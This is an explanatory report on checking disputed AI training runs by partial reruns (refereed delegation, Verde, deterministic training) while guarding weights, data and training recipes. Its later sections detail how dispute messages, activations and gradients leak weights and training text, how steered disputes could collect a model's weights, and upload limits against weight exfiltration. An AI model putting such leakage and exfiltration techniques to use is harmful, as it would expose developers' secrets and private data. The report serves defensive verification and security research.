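# Protecting Weights, Data and Algorithmic Secrets When Disputed AI Training Is Rerun

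## How a disputed training run is checked by rerunning part of it

Developers of AI models make claims about which data they used in training, how much computing the run took and which recipe it followed, and others sometimes have reason to doubt these claims. A company that paid a cloud service to train a model may suspect that the service cut the run short or secretly added data of its own. Two governments that have agreed to limit training may each suspect the other of cheating. One way to settle such a dispute is re-execution, which means running part of the training again to see whether it gives the recorded result. A rerun can settle the question exactly, but it needs the training data, the code and the half-trained model. Leading laboratories and states guard these more closely than almost anything else they own, so the rerun has to settle the dispute without revealing them.

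Three parties take part. The trainer made the disputed claim and has secrets that could be exposed. The challenger is the rival that disputes the claim. The referee decides between them, and may be a person, an organisation or a program.

### Checkpoints and commitments

A neural network is, for most purposes, a long list of numbers called weights, which training adjusts in small steps. In each step, the computer runs a batch of examples through the network (the forward pass), calculates how changing each weight would change the error (the backward pass), and passes the result to an optimizer, a rule that updates every weight. The optimizer also keeps its own state between steps. Adam, a common optimizer, stores two running averages for each weight, so its state takes up twice as much space as the weights.

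A long run repeats this step tens of thousands of times or more. During the run, the trainer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights and the optimizer state at one moment. Anyone who has a checkpoint, the next batches of data and the code can rerun part of the training from that point. For a model with 8 billion weights stored as 32-bit numbers, a checkpoint with Adam's state is about 96 gigabytes.

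Files of that size are impractical to send back and forth in a dispute, so the parties use hashes instead. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a 32-byte value. Changing one bit of the file produces an unrelated value, and there is no known practical way to find two files with the same hash. A trainer can therefore publish the hash of a checkpoint as a commitment, which keeps the checkpoint hidden but prevents the trainer from swapping it for another. Revealing the data later, so that others can hash it and compare the result with the published hash, is called opening the commitment.

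A Merkle tree does the same for many items at once. The owner hashes each item, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one value, the root, is left. To prove that an item belongs to the tree, the owner shows the item and one neighbouring hash per level. With a million items, that is 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, and the owner reveals none of the other items.

### Refereed delegation

The method for settling such a dispute predates large neural networks. *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) addresses how a weak computer can get a correct answer from several powerful ones that it does not trust. If two servers run the same program from the same starting state and report different answers, there must be a first step that both enter in the same state and leave in different states. That step has only one correct result, so at least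 one server got it wrong. A referee who finds the step can check it without rerunning the rest of the program.

The servers commit to their intermediate states, and the referee compares hashes to find the first step where the servers disagree, halving the range in doubt each round. This is called bisection, even when each round splits the range into more than two pieces. With halving, a million steps take 20 rounds. The journal version, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), proves that the client gets the correct answer if at least one server is honest, and describes Quin, a prototype for ordinary Windows programs.

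### Verde, step by step

This scheme is awkward to apply to neural networks because their state runs to gigabytes and a single step is a huge parallel computation. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts the scheme to training. A client gives one job to two hired providers, who here stand in for the trainer and the challenger. Both get the same complete program, which includes the network's structure, its initial weights, the training data and the optimizer settings.

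The first phase finds the first training step where the two sides' results differ. Hashing every step would be slow (about 15 seconds each time for an 8-billion-weight model on the processor that Arun and colleagues used), so each side saves and hashes checkpoints only at intervals. Suppose a run has one million steps, each side sends 100 hashes per round, and the trainer departed from the program at step 634,218. In the first round, each side sends a hash for every 10,000th step. The hashes match up to step 630,000 and differ at 640,000. Each side then reruns those 10,000 steps from its saved checkpoint and sends a hash for every hundredth step. These match up to step 634,200 and differ at 634,300. In the third round, each side reruns those 100 steps and sends a hash for every step, and the hashes first differ at step 634,218. Each side has sent 300 hashes, less than 10 kilobytes, and has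 rerun 10,100 steps, about 1% of the training.

With *N* checkpoints per level, each side reruns a fraction 1/*N* + 1/*N*² + 1/*N*³ + … of the run. Arun and colleagues put this at under 6% for 20 checkpoints and under 1.1% for 100. For the 8-billion-weight model, 20 checkpoints take up a few hundred gigabytes of disk space and 100 take up a few terabytes. Those sizes count only the weights, and storing Adam's state as well would triple them.

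At this point the referee could fetch the last agreed checkpoint and run the disputed step, but that would take a machine big enough to train the model. Verde therefore has a second phase, which narrows the dispute to a single operator. A training step consists of operators such as matrix multiplications and normalisations, each of which takes in arrays of numbers (tensors) and outputs others. Verde represents the whole step, including the forward pass, the backward pass and the optimizer's update, as a graph of operators in a fixed order. For every operator, each side writes a short record of the operation, the operators it connects to, and the hashes of its input and output tensors.

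The hashes of these records form the leaves of a Merkle tree, whose root served as the checkpoint's hash in the first phase. The referee checks that each party's list of records produces that same root, so a party cannot change its records between phases. The referee then finds the first record that differs between the two lists, and both parties reveal their versions of it.

What follows depends on where the two records differ:

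- **The wiring or the operation.** One side has built the graph wrongly. The referee knows the correct graph and looks it up.
- **An input.** If the input comes from the starting checkpoint, both sides have already agreed on that checkpoint's root, so the referee asks each for a Merkle proof that its version belongs there. Only the honest side can give one. If the input comes from an earlier operator, the two sides agree on that operator's record, since the disputed one is the first to differ, and the referee opens the earlier record to see which hash it contains.
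- **An output.** Only here does the referee have to calculate. It receives the input tensors, runs the one operator and compares the result with the two claims.

Arun and colleagues estimate that running one operator instead of the whole step cuts the referee's computing and communication by about a factor of 100. The largest operator in most language models, a matrix multiplication inside the attention layer, can be split further into pieces that need only dozens of megabytes of memory.

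The referee is guaranteed to accept the correct result only if at least one party is honest. If both cheated, the referee catches one of them and accepts the other's false result, so a trainer who wins against a dishonest challenger has not proved the whole run correct. This limit matters more between rivals than between hired providers.

Having two parties do the whole job also doubles the computation. *Verde Verification System In Production*, from Gensyn, which employs most of Verde's authors, describes a less computationally intensive variant in which one provider trains and a second reruns a single randomly chosen interval between checkpoints. If the run has 100 intervals, a trainer who falsified one of them has a 99% chance of going undetected, so the variant relies on a penalty far larger than the gain from cheating.

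### Why the rerun must match bit for bit

The procedure compares hashes, and the hashes of two nearly identical files are no more alike than those of two unrelated files. If two honest runs differ in the last bit of one weight, bisection will lead the referee to that difference as if it were a dispute.

Ordinary training produces such differences all the time. Computers store numbers to a limited precision and round after each operation, so the order of a sum affects its result. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that in 32-bit arithmetic, (10⁸ + 10⁻⁶) − 10⁸ gives zero, because rounding the first sum drops the 10⁻⁶, while 10⁸ − 10⁸ + 10⁻⁶ gives 10⁻⁶. A graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that does most AI training, splits a long sum among thousands of threads. The order in which it combines their results varies with the chip model and the software library, and in some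 routines with which thread finishes first. These small differences grow over many training steps.

Accepting results that are only close to the original leaves room for cheating, and researchers have forged training records that passed earlier checks of this sort. Even a small deviation can be harmful. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) point out in *OPEN-1B* that a few data points can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen input triggers.

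The first attempts to get exact matches between different GPUs took two approaches. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) lets the order of operations vary and removes the resulting differences by rounding. The trainer and the auditor, who retrains the model to check it, both calculate in 64-bit numbers and round to 32 bits after each layer, which removes nearly all the differences. Occasionally a value falls so close to the boundary between two 32-bit numbers that one GPU rounds up and the other rounds down. The trainer therefore logs its rounding directions, and the auditor copies them for values close to a boundary. This method produced identical models on three types of NVIDIA GPU, but training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor.

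The main weakness was the size of the logs. GPT-2 had 117 million weights, which was small for a language model even then, but its logs took 18 to 20 megabytes per training step after compression. A million steps would produce about 18 terabytes. The auditor needed almost none of this data, at most about 25 corrections per step on average.

RepOps, the library that Arun and colleagues built for Verde, fixes the order of additions instead. In a matrix multiplication, each entry of the result is a separate sum. RepOps lets the GPU compute different entries in parallel but adds up the terms of each one in the same sequence on every machine, so no logs are necessary. The slowdown depended heavily on the hardware and the model. Compared with standard software, training a Llama model with 1 billion weights took 67% longer on an A100 GPU and 374% longer on the older, smaller T4. This first version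 worked only in 32-bit precision and on a single GPU, whereas serious training runs use many.

### Deterministic training in 2026

The single-GPU limit no longer holds. In September 2026, Donaghy and colleagues released Gensyn's Open-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion weights that was trained for about 28 days on 48 H100 GPUs. Anyone can replay any step of the run on a single machine, even an Apple laptop or a computer with no GPU, and get a result that is identical bit for bit. To make this possible, the team fixed the order of sums inside each GPU, the order of the training data regardless of the number of machines, and the order in which the machines combine their gradients (the per-weight corrections computed in the backward pass).

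Without hashing, training on the full cluster ran at about a fifth of the speed of well-optimised standard software. The actual run hashed at every step, and Donaghy and colleagues report that it processed 169,000 tokens a second, against 1,136,000 for the standard software, a slowdown of 6.7 times. They expect to remove most of the slowdown from hashing by moving it onto the GPUs.

Donaghy and colleagues distinguish determinism from reproducibility. A deterministic computation gives the same bits each time on the same machine. A reproducible one, in their usage, also does so across different kinds of hardware, which is much harder to achieve. In a dispute, the distinction affects what equipment the referee needs. If the referee can get the same GPUs and software as the trainer, determinism is enough, and it now adds fairly little overhead.

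Qiang and colleagues, some of whom work at ByteDance, write that industry is increasingly adopting deterministic training as standard practice, mainly because it makes faults easier to trace. Determinism slows training most in the backward pass of the attention layer, where the deterministic mode of FlashAttention-3, a widely used program, cuts throughput by up to 37.9%. Their scheduling method speeds up that pass by up to 1.28 times. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it built deterministic routines for training and running its models with "minimal performance overhead". Its engineers gave each processing unit in the GPU a separate buffer for its part of a sum, then added the buffers in a fixed order.

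Researchers have also made progress on reproducing arithmetic that was not designed for checking. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, reverse-engineered the order in which cuBLAS, NVIDIA's closed library for matrix multiplication, adds its sums, and wrote a replacement that matches it bit for bit on two generations of GPU. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026), which concerns agreements between rival nations, predicted every bit of a language model's calculations on several NVIDIA GPUs using only CPUs. The verifier needs to know the hardware, the software versions, how the work was split among GPUs and how many requests ran together. Cankaya's method covers running a finished model, but training adds the backward pass, where standard routines often let threads add their results in whatever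 order they finish, and no record of the set-up will recover that order.

Exact reruns can work, as Open-1B shows, but the trainer must choose deterministic software and make commitments before the run begins. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) calls training inherently non-reproducible and concludes that "a hash mismatch proves nothing", which is right for a run that nobody prepared for checking but wrong in general. *OVIG* (2026) objects more mildly that exact replay is hard to deploy in optimised training on mixed hardware, and proposes comparing gradients within a margin.

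*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) also uses a tolerance. Its verifier reruns randomly drawn segments of a committed run and screens the whole run with statistics. In tests on very small networks (at most 500,000 weights), the scheme caught most of the attempted cheating but rejected up to 4.4% of honest runs, a worrying rate if each rejection is an accusation against a foreign government. If a share *s* of the segments is fabricated, *k* random draws will hit at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*. When 1% of the segments are fabricated, a 95% chance of hitting one takes about 300 draws. Random sampling will almost always miss a single altered step in a million, but bisection will always find it if there is a second, honest record to compare with.

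### The missing second record

When rivals dispute a training run, there is usually no second record of it. Verde assumes that both parties run the same known program and that the referee holds the model's graph, initial weights and training data. A client who hires two providers can hand all this out at the start, and Gensyn describes the graph and data as being agreed on before any computing begins. Open-1B's auditors have this information because Gensyn published the data, checkpoints and training code. Srivastava and colleagues have the trainer give the auditor the architecture, random numbers and training settings. They concede that for a closed model, their method works only if the trainer is willing to show the auditor the weights.

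A competing laboratory or a foreign government has none of these things. It cannot produce its own hashes, so bisection cannot begin. The referee also needs the graph to rule on a dispute about how operations are connected, and the data to check whether a step used the batch the trainer declared. Giving the challenger the program would make the protocol work, but it would expose everything the trainer wants to protect. An opponent can learn something even from the hashes and opened tensors in a Verde dispute.

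The second record can come from rerunning the training, or one interval of it from a committed checkpoint, in a setting that the challenger believes is honest and the trainer believes is leakproof. For an 8-billion-weight model, this means bringing the 96-gigabyte checkpoint, the batches for the interval and the working training code into that setting. Otherwise, the trainer must replace the rerun with a cryptographic proof that the computation was correct, which Arun and colleagues estimated in 2025 takes at least ten thousand times as much work as the computation itself.

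## What is secret, from whom, and what counts as a leak

A rerun needs the checkpoint, data and code. These differ enormously in size and in what a rival could do with them, so a safeguard that works for one can be useless for another.

### What the trainer has to lose

A rival who copies a model's final weights can run the model at once, adapt it and sell its output without doing any research. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US research organisation RAND, contrasts weights with the techniques and know-how behind them. A stolen technique gives the thief no working model, but the thief can use it in every model it trains afterwards. The report's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A competitor who learned this method before its publication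 could have made each of its later models much more useful. For similar reasons, *Lock Down the Labs*, from the essay series *Situational Awareness*, argued that laboratories need strong security for algorithmic secrets years before they need equally strong security for weights.

A technique is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it, although a thief who lacks them can sell it. In a dispute between leading laboratories or states, the challenger usually has all three.

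The assets compare roughly as follows for a model with 405 billion weights, the size of Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. The sizes assume that the weights are stored in BF16, which takes two bytes per number, and Adam's running averages in 32-bit numbers.

| Asset | What a rival gains | Size | How long it stays valuable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final weights | A working model | 810 GB | Until the rival has something better, often months |
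| Intermediate checkpoint | A partly trained model to finish; late in the run, nearly the final one | About 4 TB with Adam's state | About as long as the final weights |
| Training data | Material for other models, and a view of what the trainer selected | Terabytes of text | Years, if the data is hard to replace |
| Training code | A working pipeline and most of the methods in it | Megabytes | Months to years, as hardware and methods change |
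| Architecture | The design of the network | Kilobytes or less | Weeks to years |
| Hyperparameters (settings such as batch size and learning rate) | Values that otherwise take costly trial runs to find | Often under a kilobyte | Weeks to years; some suit only one size of model |
| Record of failed experiments | Dead ends to avoid | From one sentence to terabytes of logs | As long as others might try the same ideas |

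The lifetimes are the least certain entries in the table. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that some techniques give an edge for weeks and others for years, but they do not try to estimate the value of individual techniques. General progress erodes all of these advantages. From 2012 to 2023, the computing needed to reach a given level of language-model performance halved about every eight months. At that pace, a technique that halves the computing needed for training gives a lead of about eight months.

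The rows also overlap. The code contains the architecture and hyperparameters. The shapes of the arrays in a checkpoint show much of the architecture even without the code, so a trainer who hands over a checkpoint also hands over part of the recipe.

A rerun does not need the record of failed experiments, so the developer can withhold it, though it may be the most expensive item to reproduce. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run of its V3 model at $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and trial runs. Outside analysts cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimated that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware. That hardware served many purposes, so the difference does not measure what the failed experiments cost, but it does suggest that following a finished training recipe costs far less than developing one.

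### Why rivals refuse to share

Trainers have recent reasons to expect that a competitor will use whatever it can see. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation, which means training their own models on the outputs of American ones. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) says that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens (word fragments) through millions of requests since late 2024, some of them sent through proxy services that got around regional restrictions. The agencies believe that the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation, and that it greatly reduced the time and money the companies needed to train leading models.

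China's commerce ministry called the charges groundless and threatened countermeasures, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry described distillation as a common and neutral technique that American companies also use, some of them on Chinese models. Stan's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry also rejected the advisory.

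The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the sources for DeepSeek's V3 and R1, which cannot be right as written. V3 came out in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, but both American models came out in the second half of 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of the DeepSeek models.

Even so, the quarrel shows why a trainer would resist a rerun. Developers sell their models' outputs to the public. If those outputs alone save a competitor time and money, a checkpoint or the training code could save far more. The two governments also disagree about whether learning from a rival's model this way is wrong, so an agreement on reruns would have to spell out what each party may see instead of relying on a shared sense of what counts as misuse.

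Companies lose trade-secret protection if they fail to take reasonable measures to keep the information secret, as Bloomberg Government's *AI Will Force Trade Secret Calculus Shift, Escalate Tactics* explains. A company that showed its training recipe to a referee without strict confidentiality terms could lose both the secret and its legal protection.

Trainers differ in what they keep secret. DeepSeek publishes the final weights of its main models, so a dispute could not expose them, but a company that publishes its final weights may still keep its training data and code private.

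### Who might receive the secrets

The challenger is usually the most dangerous recipient, since it competes directly with the trainer. The referee needs only enough information to reach a verdict, but a human referee remembers what they read and may later work for a competitor. Hackers may also break into the referee's computers. One party can be both challenger and referee. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency checks nuclear agreements as a third party, whereas the United States and the Soviet Union checked each other. When rivals inspect each other, the challenger learns everything the referee learns.

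The site host runs the building where the rerun takes place. It controls the doors, power supply and network cables, so it can measure traffic and electricity use even if it cannot read the disks. If it also built the site, it could have hidden equipment in the walls. The hardware vendor designed the chips and usually decides which low-level software they will accept, though it may never come near the building. Baker and colleagues count untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems for any check that relies on features built into AI chips.

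A state may act through any of these parties. It can order a company on its territory to hand over what the company has seen, recruit an employee, or combine partial information from several sources, such as the challenger's copy of the messages and the host's record of power use. So the trainer needs to know whether a protocol hides the recipe even if the challenger pools its information with the host or the vendor.

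### Two standards for a leak

Baker and colleagues define a leak as any unauthorised access, whether or not the information becomes public, and treat narrow access for checking compliance as authorised. How narrow that access must be is a separate choice, with two main standards.

Under the strict standard, an observer learns only the verdict. Cryptographers define this precisely by asking whether someone without the trainer's secrets could have faked everything the observer sees. The observer's view is everything it receives or can measure, including the messages, any opened data and how long each reply took. Let *w* be the trainer's secrets, *x* what the observer knew beforehand (the published commitments, for example) and *v* the verdict. The protocol meets the standard if, for every way the observer might behave, there is an efficient program, called a simulator, that is given only *x*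 and *v* and whose output Sim(*x*, *v*) no practical test can distinguish from the real View(*x*, *w*). Anything the observer could work out from the real dispute, it could also work out by running the simulator, so the observer learns nothing from the dispute beyond the verdict. Zero-knowledge proofs aim to meet this standard.

If the referee's machine announces the verdict as soon as the rerun finishes, the observer learns how long the rerun took, which hints at the size of the model. Even this small leak fails the simulation test, because the simulator cannot reproduce the delay from the verdict. Announcing the verdict at a time fixed in advance solves the problem.

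The standard also applies to each observer separately. If the trainer shows the referee everything and the referee tells the challenger only the verdict, the protocol meets the standard for the challenger but fails it for the referee.

The weaker standard limits how much information can leave, whatever it is about. Baker and colleagues describe computing clusters that let in a lot of information but let out only a little, such as a finding on compliance. A protocol meets the standard with a limit of *k* bits if the observer can receive at most 2^*k* different outputs over the whole dispute. Outputs count as different if they differ in content, timing or order. The limit must hold even if an attacker controls the machine inside and picks the most useful output. The observer's chance of guessing any given secret can then rise by a factor of at most 2^*k*. With ten bits, a one-in-a-million chance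 rises to at most about one in a thousand.

A dispute that meets the strict standard and ends in a yes-or-no verdict effectively releases one bit. But limiting a machine to one bit of output is not enough to meet the standard, because an attacker could make it release the first bit of the weights instead of the verdict.

### What an output limit does for weights

The weights of the 405-billion-weight model take up 6.48 trillion bits. If each dispute could release 1,000 bits and an attacker controlled all of them, stealing the whole file would take about 6.5 billion disputes, or about 205 years at one dispute per second. A thief would compress the file first. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) estimates that weights can shrink by a factor of 16 to 100 if the thief repairs the damage with further training. Even at a factor of 100, the theft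 would need about 65 million disputes.

In *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, published by Redwood Research in 2024, Ryan Greenblatt proposed using the large size of model weights to make them harder to steal, though he expected that others already knew of the idea. If a company serves a model from a data centre whose cables can carry only a limited total amount of data out, attackers who have taken over every computer inside still cannot send out the weights, and would have to get past the building's physical security. Greenblatt gave this about a 25% chance of working reliably and fairly cheaply, and about a 60% chance of being at least a useful line of defence.

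The difficulty is that such a company has to send answers out to its customers. Greenblatt proposed compressing the answers using a weaker model outside the protected area. He calculated that a future model of 100 terabytes could write a short book for every person on Earth while sending out data equal to only a tenth of its size. The calculation assumed compression to 0.1 bits per token. The experiment in the same post reached less than 1 bit per token, but it made 0.1 look unlikely without further measures.

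Later estimates are less encouraging for companies that serve many customers. *Text compression can help secure model weights* (2026) estimates that OpenAI produces about a terabyte of text a day and that a leading model is about a terabyte in size, so a limit on uploads would delay a thief by only about a day. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, had already proposed adding a second check, in which a separate server recomputes the model's answers and flags any the model was unlikely to produce. This leaves little room for hidden data, and they estimate that it would stretch the theft of a one-terabyte model from about one day to more than 200.

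A limit on outgoing data is much easier to enforce during a dispute than in a commercial service, because only a verdict needs to leave the equipment. The limit can therefore be far lower than any commercial service could operate under.

Some objections to Greenblatt's scheme still apply. One, raised in a comment on *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, is that small leaks add up. At 128 bytes per user session and 10 million sessions a month, a 640-gigabyte model would take over 40 years to leak, but with a billion sessions a month it would take about five months. The parties to a rerun agreement should therefore cap the total output across all their disputes as well as the output of each one. Greenblatt also noted that attackers could use the model inside the data centre without stealing it, or smuggle out storage devices.

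Size also gives less protection to a trainer whose secret is a small addition to a public model. Companies often adapt such a model by training a LoRA adapter, a separate file of 10 to 200 megabytes. *Text compression can help secure model weights* estimates that an adapter could leak out through a small team's ordinary traffic in 20 minutes to 8 hours. If each dispute leaked 1,000 bits, however, even a 10-megabyte adapter would take 80,000 disputes to leak.

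### What an output limit does for algorithmic secrets

The same 1,000 bits are 125 bytes, which is enough to hold many algorithmic secrets. For example, a learning-rate schedule sets how large the changes to the weights are at each stage of training, and a complete one can fit in 80 characters: "Warm up over 2,000 steps to 0.0003, then cosine decay to 0.00003 at step 500,000". The name of a method is even shorter. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues conclude that techniques have no natural "size defense". Some of the most valuable, such as the attention mechanism behind modern language models, are simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

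A rival needs even fewer bits if it already knows the options. Picking out one of 16 known optimizers takes 4 bits, and one of a million combinations of settings takes 20.

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) tested how much ten bits of help can improve a small language model's answers. The small model asked a larger one ten yes-or-no questions about a problem and then revised its answer. It then solved 23% to 72% of the problems that only larger models had solved before on easier tests, and 7% to 38% on harder ones. When the small model answered its own questions, it often did nearly as well (19% against 23% on school mathematics), and it did better on a competition mathematics test, so much of the gain came from the extra thinking rather than the ten bits. The experiment is weak evidence about stolen recipes, but the arithmetic of picking from known options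 does not depend on it.

To protect algorithmic secrets, the trainer has to control the output's content as well as its length. Baker and colleagues suggest that the program both sides approve could restrict the challenger's tests, for example by letting them run a model but not read its individual weights. The trainer could also ask to read each test in advance, but a dishonest trainer could then prepare for the test and pass it while still cheating.

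Even the strict standard does not hide what can be inferred from the verdict itself. A challenger who can choose which claims to dispute can use each verdict to learn a yes-or-no fact about the training recipe, and 20 well-chosen verdicts are enough to identify one combination of settings among a million.

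## What the messages in a dispute reveal

Arun and colleagues designed Verde for two providers who both hold the whole program, so its messages don't reveal secrets to either of them. Rivals, however, can learn secrets from the same messages. The bisection transcript contains everything that the two sides and the referee send each other while they narrow down the dispute. Someone who knows nothing about the run can learn parts of the training recipe from it, and the last message may contain a piece of the model or of the training text.

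The choice of referee determines who can read the messages in a dispute. In Verde, each side sends its hashes to the referee, who tells both sides only where the hashes first differ. If the referee is a program on a public blockchain, one option Arun and colleagues suggest, anyone can read every message.

### Message by message

The table follows a dispute from beginning to end. Arun and colleagues specify what each message contains but do not discuss what a hostile reader could learn from it, so the right-hand column is inferred from the format.

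| Message | Contents specified for Verde | What an observer can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the final checkpoint | 32 bytes | Nothing about the weights, though it would confirm a stolen copy |
| Checkpoint hashes, one list per round | Hashes at regular intervals | The number of checkpoints and of training steps |
| The referee's reply | The position of the first difference | How far the two records agree, so a challenger who guessed at the recipe learns how far the guess was right |
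| Operator list for the disputed step | One hash per operator, in order | The number of operators, and roughly the number of layers |
| Opened record | The operation and its attributes, its connections, and the hashes of its input and output tensors | A piece of the architecture, and perhaps some optimizer settings |
| Evidence about a disputed input | A Merkle proof, or the record of an earlier operator | Where the tensor belongs in the step, or a second piece of the architecture |
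| Input tensors for a disputed output | The arrays themselves | Their shapes, and the weights, activations or gradients in them |

An observer can work out the number of training steps from the number of rounds and the hashes sent in each. In the earlier example, each side sent 100 hashes in each of three rounds and ended at single steps, so the run had 100 × 100 × 100 = 1 million steps. If the trainer has said publicly that it used 15 trillion tokens, the observer also learns one of the hyperparameters, an average batch size of 15 million tokens.

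The length of the operator list is a similar clue to the network's size. Language models stack many layers of the same design. If each layer adds 60 operators to a training step and everything else adds 20, a list of 1,940 hashes means the model has 32 layers. An observer does not know these two numbers, but can count the operators in published designs and check which designs fit the list's length.

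An opened record reveals far more specific information. Its attributes are options such as whether to transpose an input, and those in a record from the optimizer's update could include the learning rate. If the record shows an unusual connection, such as one that skips several layers, that connection may be the technique the trainer wanted to hide.

### How disputes over different operators add up

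To settle a dispute over an output, the referee needs the operator's input tensors, which can include a whole matrix of weights. In Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, the feed-forward part of each layer, which processes every token separately, uses matrices of 4,096 by 14,336 numbers. One such matrix holds 58.7 million weights, or 0.7% of the model, and takes up 235 megabytes in 32-bit numbers. One dispute can therefore reveal nearly 2 billion bits, about 2 million times the 1,000-bit limit discussed earlier.

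Each of the 32 layers has three of these matrices. A challenger who could steer disputes towards them would have 5.6 billion weights, or 70% of the model, after 96 disputes. The model has 291 weight arrays, so 291 disputes would be enough to collect every weight. The disputes could concern different training steps. Late in a run the weights change slowly, so matrices from nearby steps would probably fit together well enough for a little further training to repair the model.

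Sending the activations and the result instead of the weights would still expose the weights. The operator calculates *Y* = *XW*, where *X* holds the activations, with one row of 4,096 numbers for each token, *W* is the weight matrix, and *Y* is the result. A few pages of text are enough to give *X* 4,096 linearly independent rows, and anyone with *X* and *Y* can then solve for *W*, apart from small rounding errors.

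A dispute over the optimizer's update would reveal the most. The update's inputs are the weights, their gradient and both of Adam's running averages, so the referee would receive about 940 megabytes for one of the large matrices.

### From activations to training text

Some operators take the training text itself as input. The embedding lookup at the start of the network turns each token's number into a row of values, and the loss calculation at the end compares the model's predictions with the actual next tokens. A dispute over either operator would give the referee the batch in readable form.

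Most other operators in the forward pass work on activations, the intermediate values that the network computes from the text. Activations can reveal that text, although they look like noise and developers have often treated them as safe to share. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that in standard language models trained by gradient descent from a random start, two different texts produce different activations with probability one. The proof does not cover the Adam optimizer, but the paper also compares about 5 billion pairs of texts on existing models and reports no pair with the same activations.

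SIPIT, Nikolaou and colleagues' method for recovering text from activations, works because a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. The attacker tries candidates for the first token until one reproduces the first token's activations, then keeps it and moves on to the second. Gradients guide the search, so the attacker tries only a small part of the vocabulary. On GPT-2 Small, SIPIT recovered 100 texts of 20 tokens without an error, in 28 seconds each on average. On a version of Llama 3.1 8B compressed to 4 bits per weight, it recovered 50 texts of 10 tokens, also without an error, in about nine minutes each.

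A second team, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), reproduced the effect with a slower method in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*. They completely recovered 66.9% of 10-token texts from the last layer of GPT-2, and 97.5% with a longer and wider search. SIPIT was 27 to 47 times as fast on the same texts and made no mistakes. The slower method has the advantage that an attacker can tell which passages to trust without seeing the original, because the mismatch with the leaked activations jumps by many orders of magnitude after a wrong guess.

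Both methods need the weights of every layer below the leaked activations, which a challenger normally lacks. The attack in *Stealing Training Data from Large Language Models in Decentralized Training* (Dai, Lu and Zhou, 2025) needs less access. The attacker ran one of six groups of layers in a shared fine-tuning job and saw only the activations from the previous group. It recorded the activations that public text produced in the job's starting model, which was public, and trained a second network to turn activations back into words. On models of up to 8 billion weights, the reconstructions scored 0.80 to 0.98 on ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap where 1 is a perfect match. On GPT2-XL, the attacker recovered 62% of the private email addresses exactly.

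This worked because fine-tuning hardly changes a model's early layers, so the public model was a good substitute for the fine-tuned one. When a laboratory trains a model from scratch, no similar public model exists, so the result provides little evidence about disputes over such runs.

Activations from the first layer are a special case because they may be readable without any weights. In Llama-style models, the first attention layer receives a rescaled copy of each token's embedding, so every occurrence of a token produces the same row. The array is in effect a substitution cipher with up to 128,000 symbols. An attacker with enough text could start to break it by counting how often each row occurs.

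The model's final outputs are harder to reverse. In *GPT, But Backwards*, Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) recovered natural text of up to 17 tokens from the scores that a model gives to each possible next token. They had full access to the weights and tested models with 33 million to 3 billion weights.

### From gradients to training text

In 2019, Zhu and colleagues showed that a gradient can reveal the examples that produced it. Early attacks on text worked only for short passages in small batches, but later ones exploit the structure of the gradient. The gradient of a weight matrix is *X*ᵀ*G*, where *X* holds the activations entering the layer, one row per token, and *G* holds the error signal coming back. If the batch has fewer tokens than the model's hidden dimension (the length of each row of *X*), the gradient usually determines a subspace that contains every row of *X*. An attacker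 who knows the weights can then search for the batch's tokens by testing which tokens fit into that subspace, because few wrong ones do.

*TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) tested such a search on Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with 4 billion weights. The search recovered text with a ROUGE-1 score of 98.8% from the gradient of a single 16-token passage, and 92.2% from batches of eight passages. Storing the gradients in BF16, a 16-bit format common in training, lowered the score for batches of four only from 99.1% to 94.5%. Random noise protected the text better. At a level that barely harmed fine-tuning, it cut the score to 71% for one passage and 19% for eight.

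Larger batches leak text too. *SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) attacked batches of 16 film reviews, each up to 512 tokens long, on a model with 6 billion weights. It scored 76.4% on ROUGE-L, which also takes word order into account, while the best earlier method scored 31.6%. It still recovered meaningful text from batches of 128 reviews.

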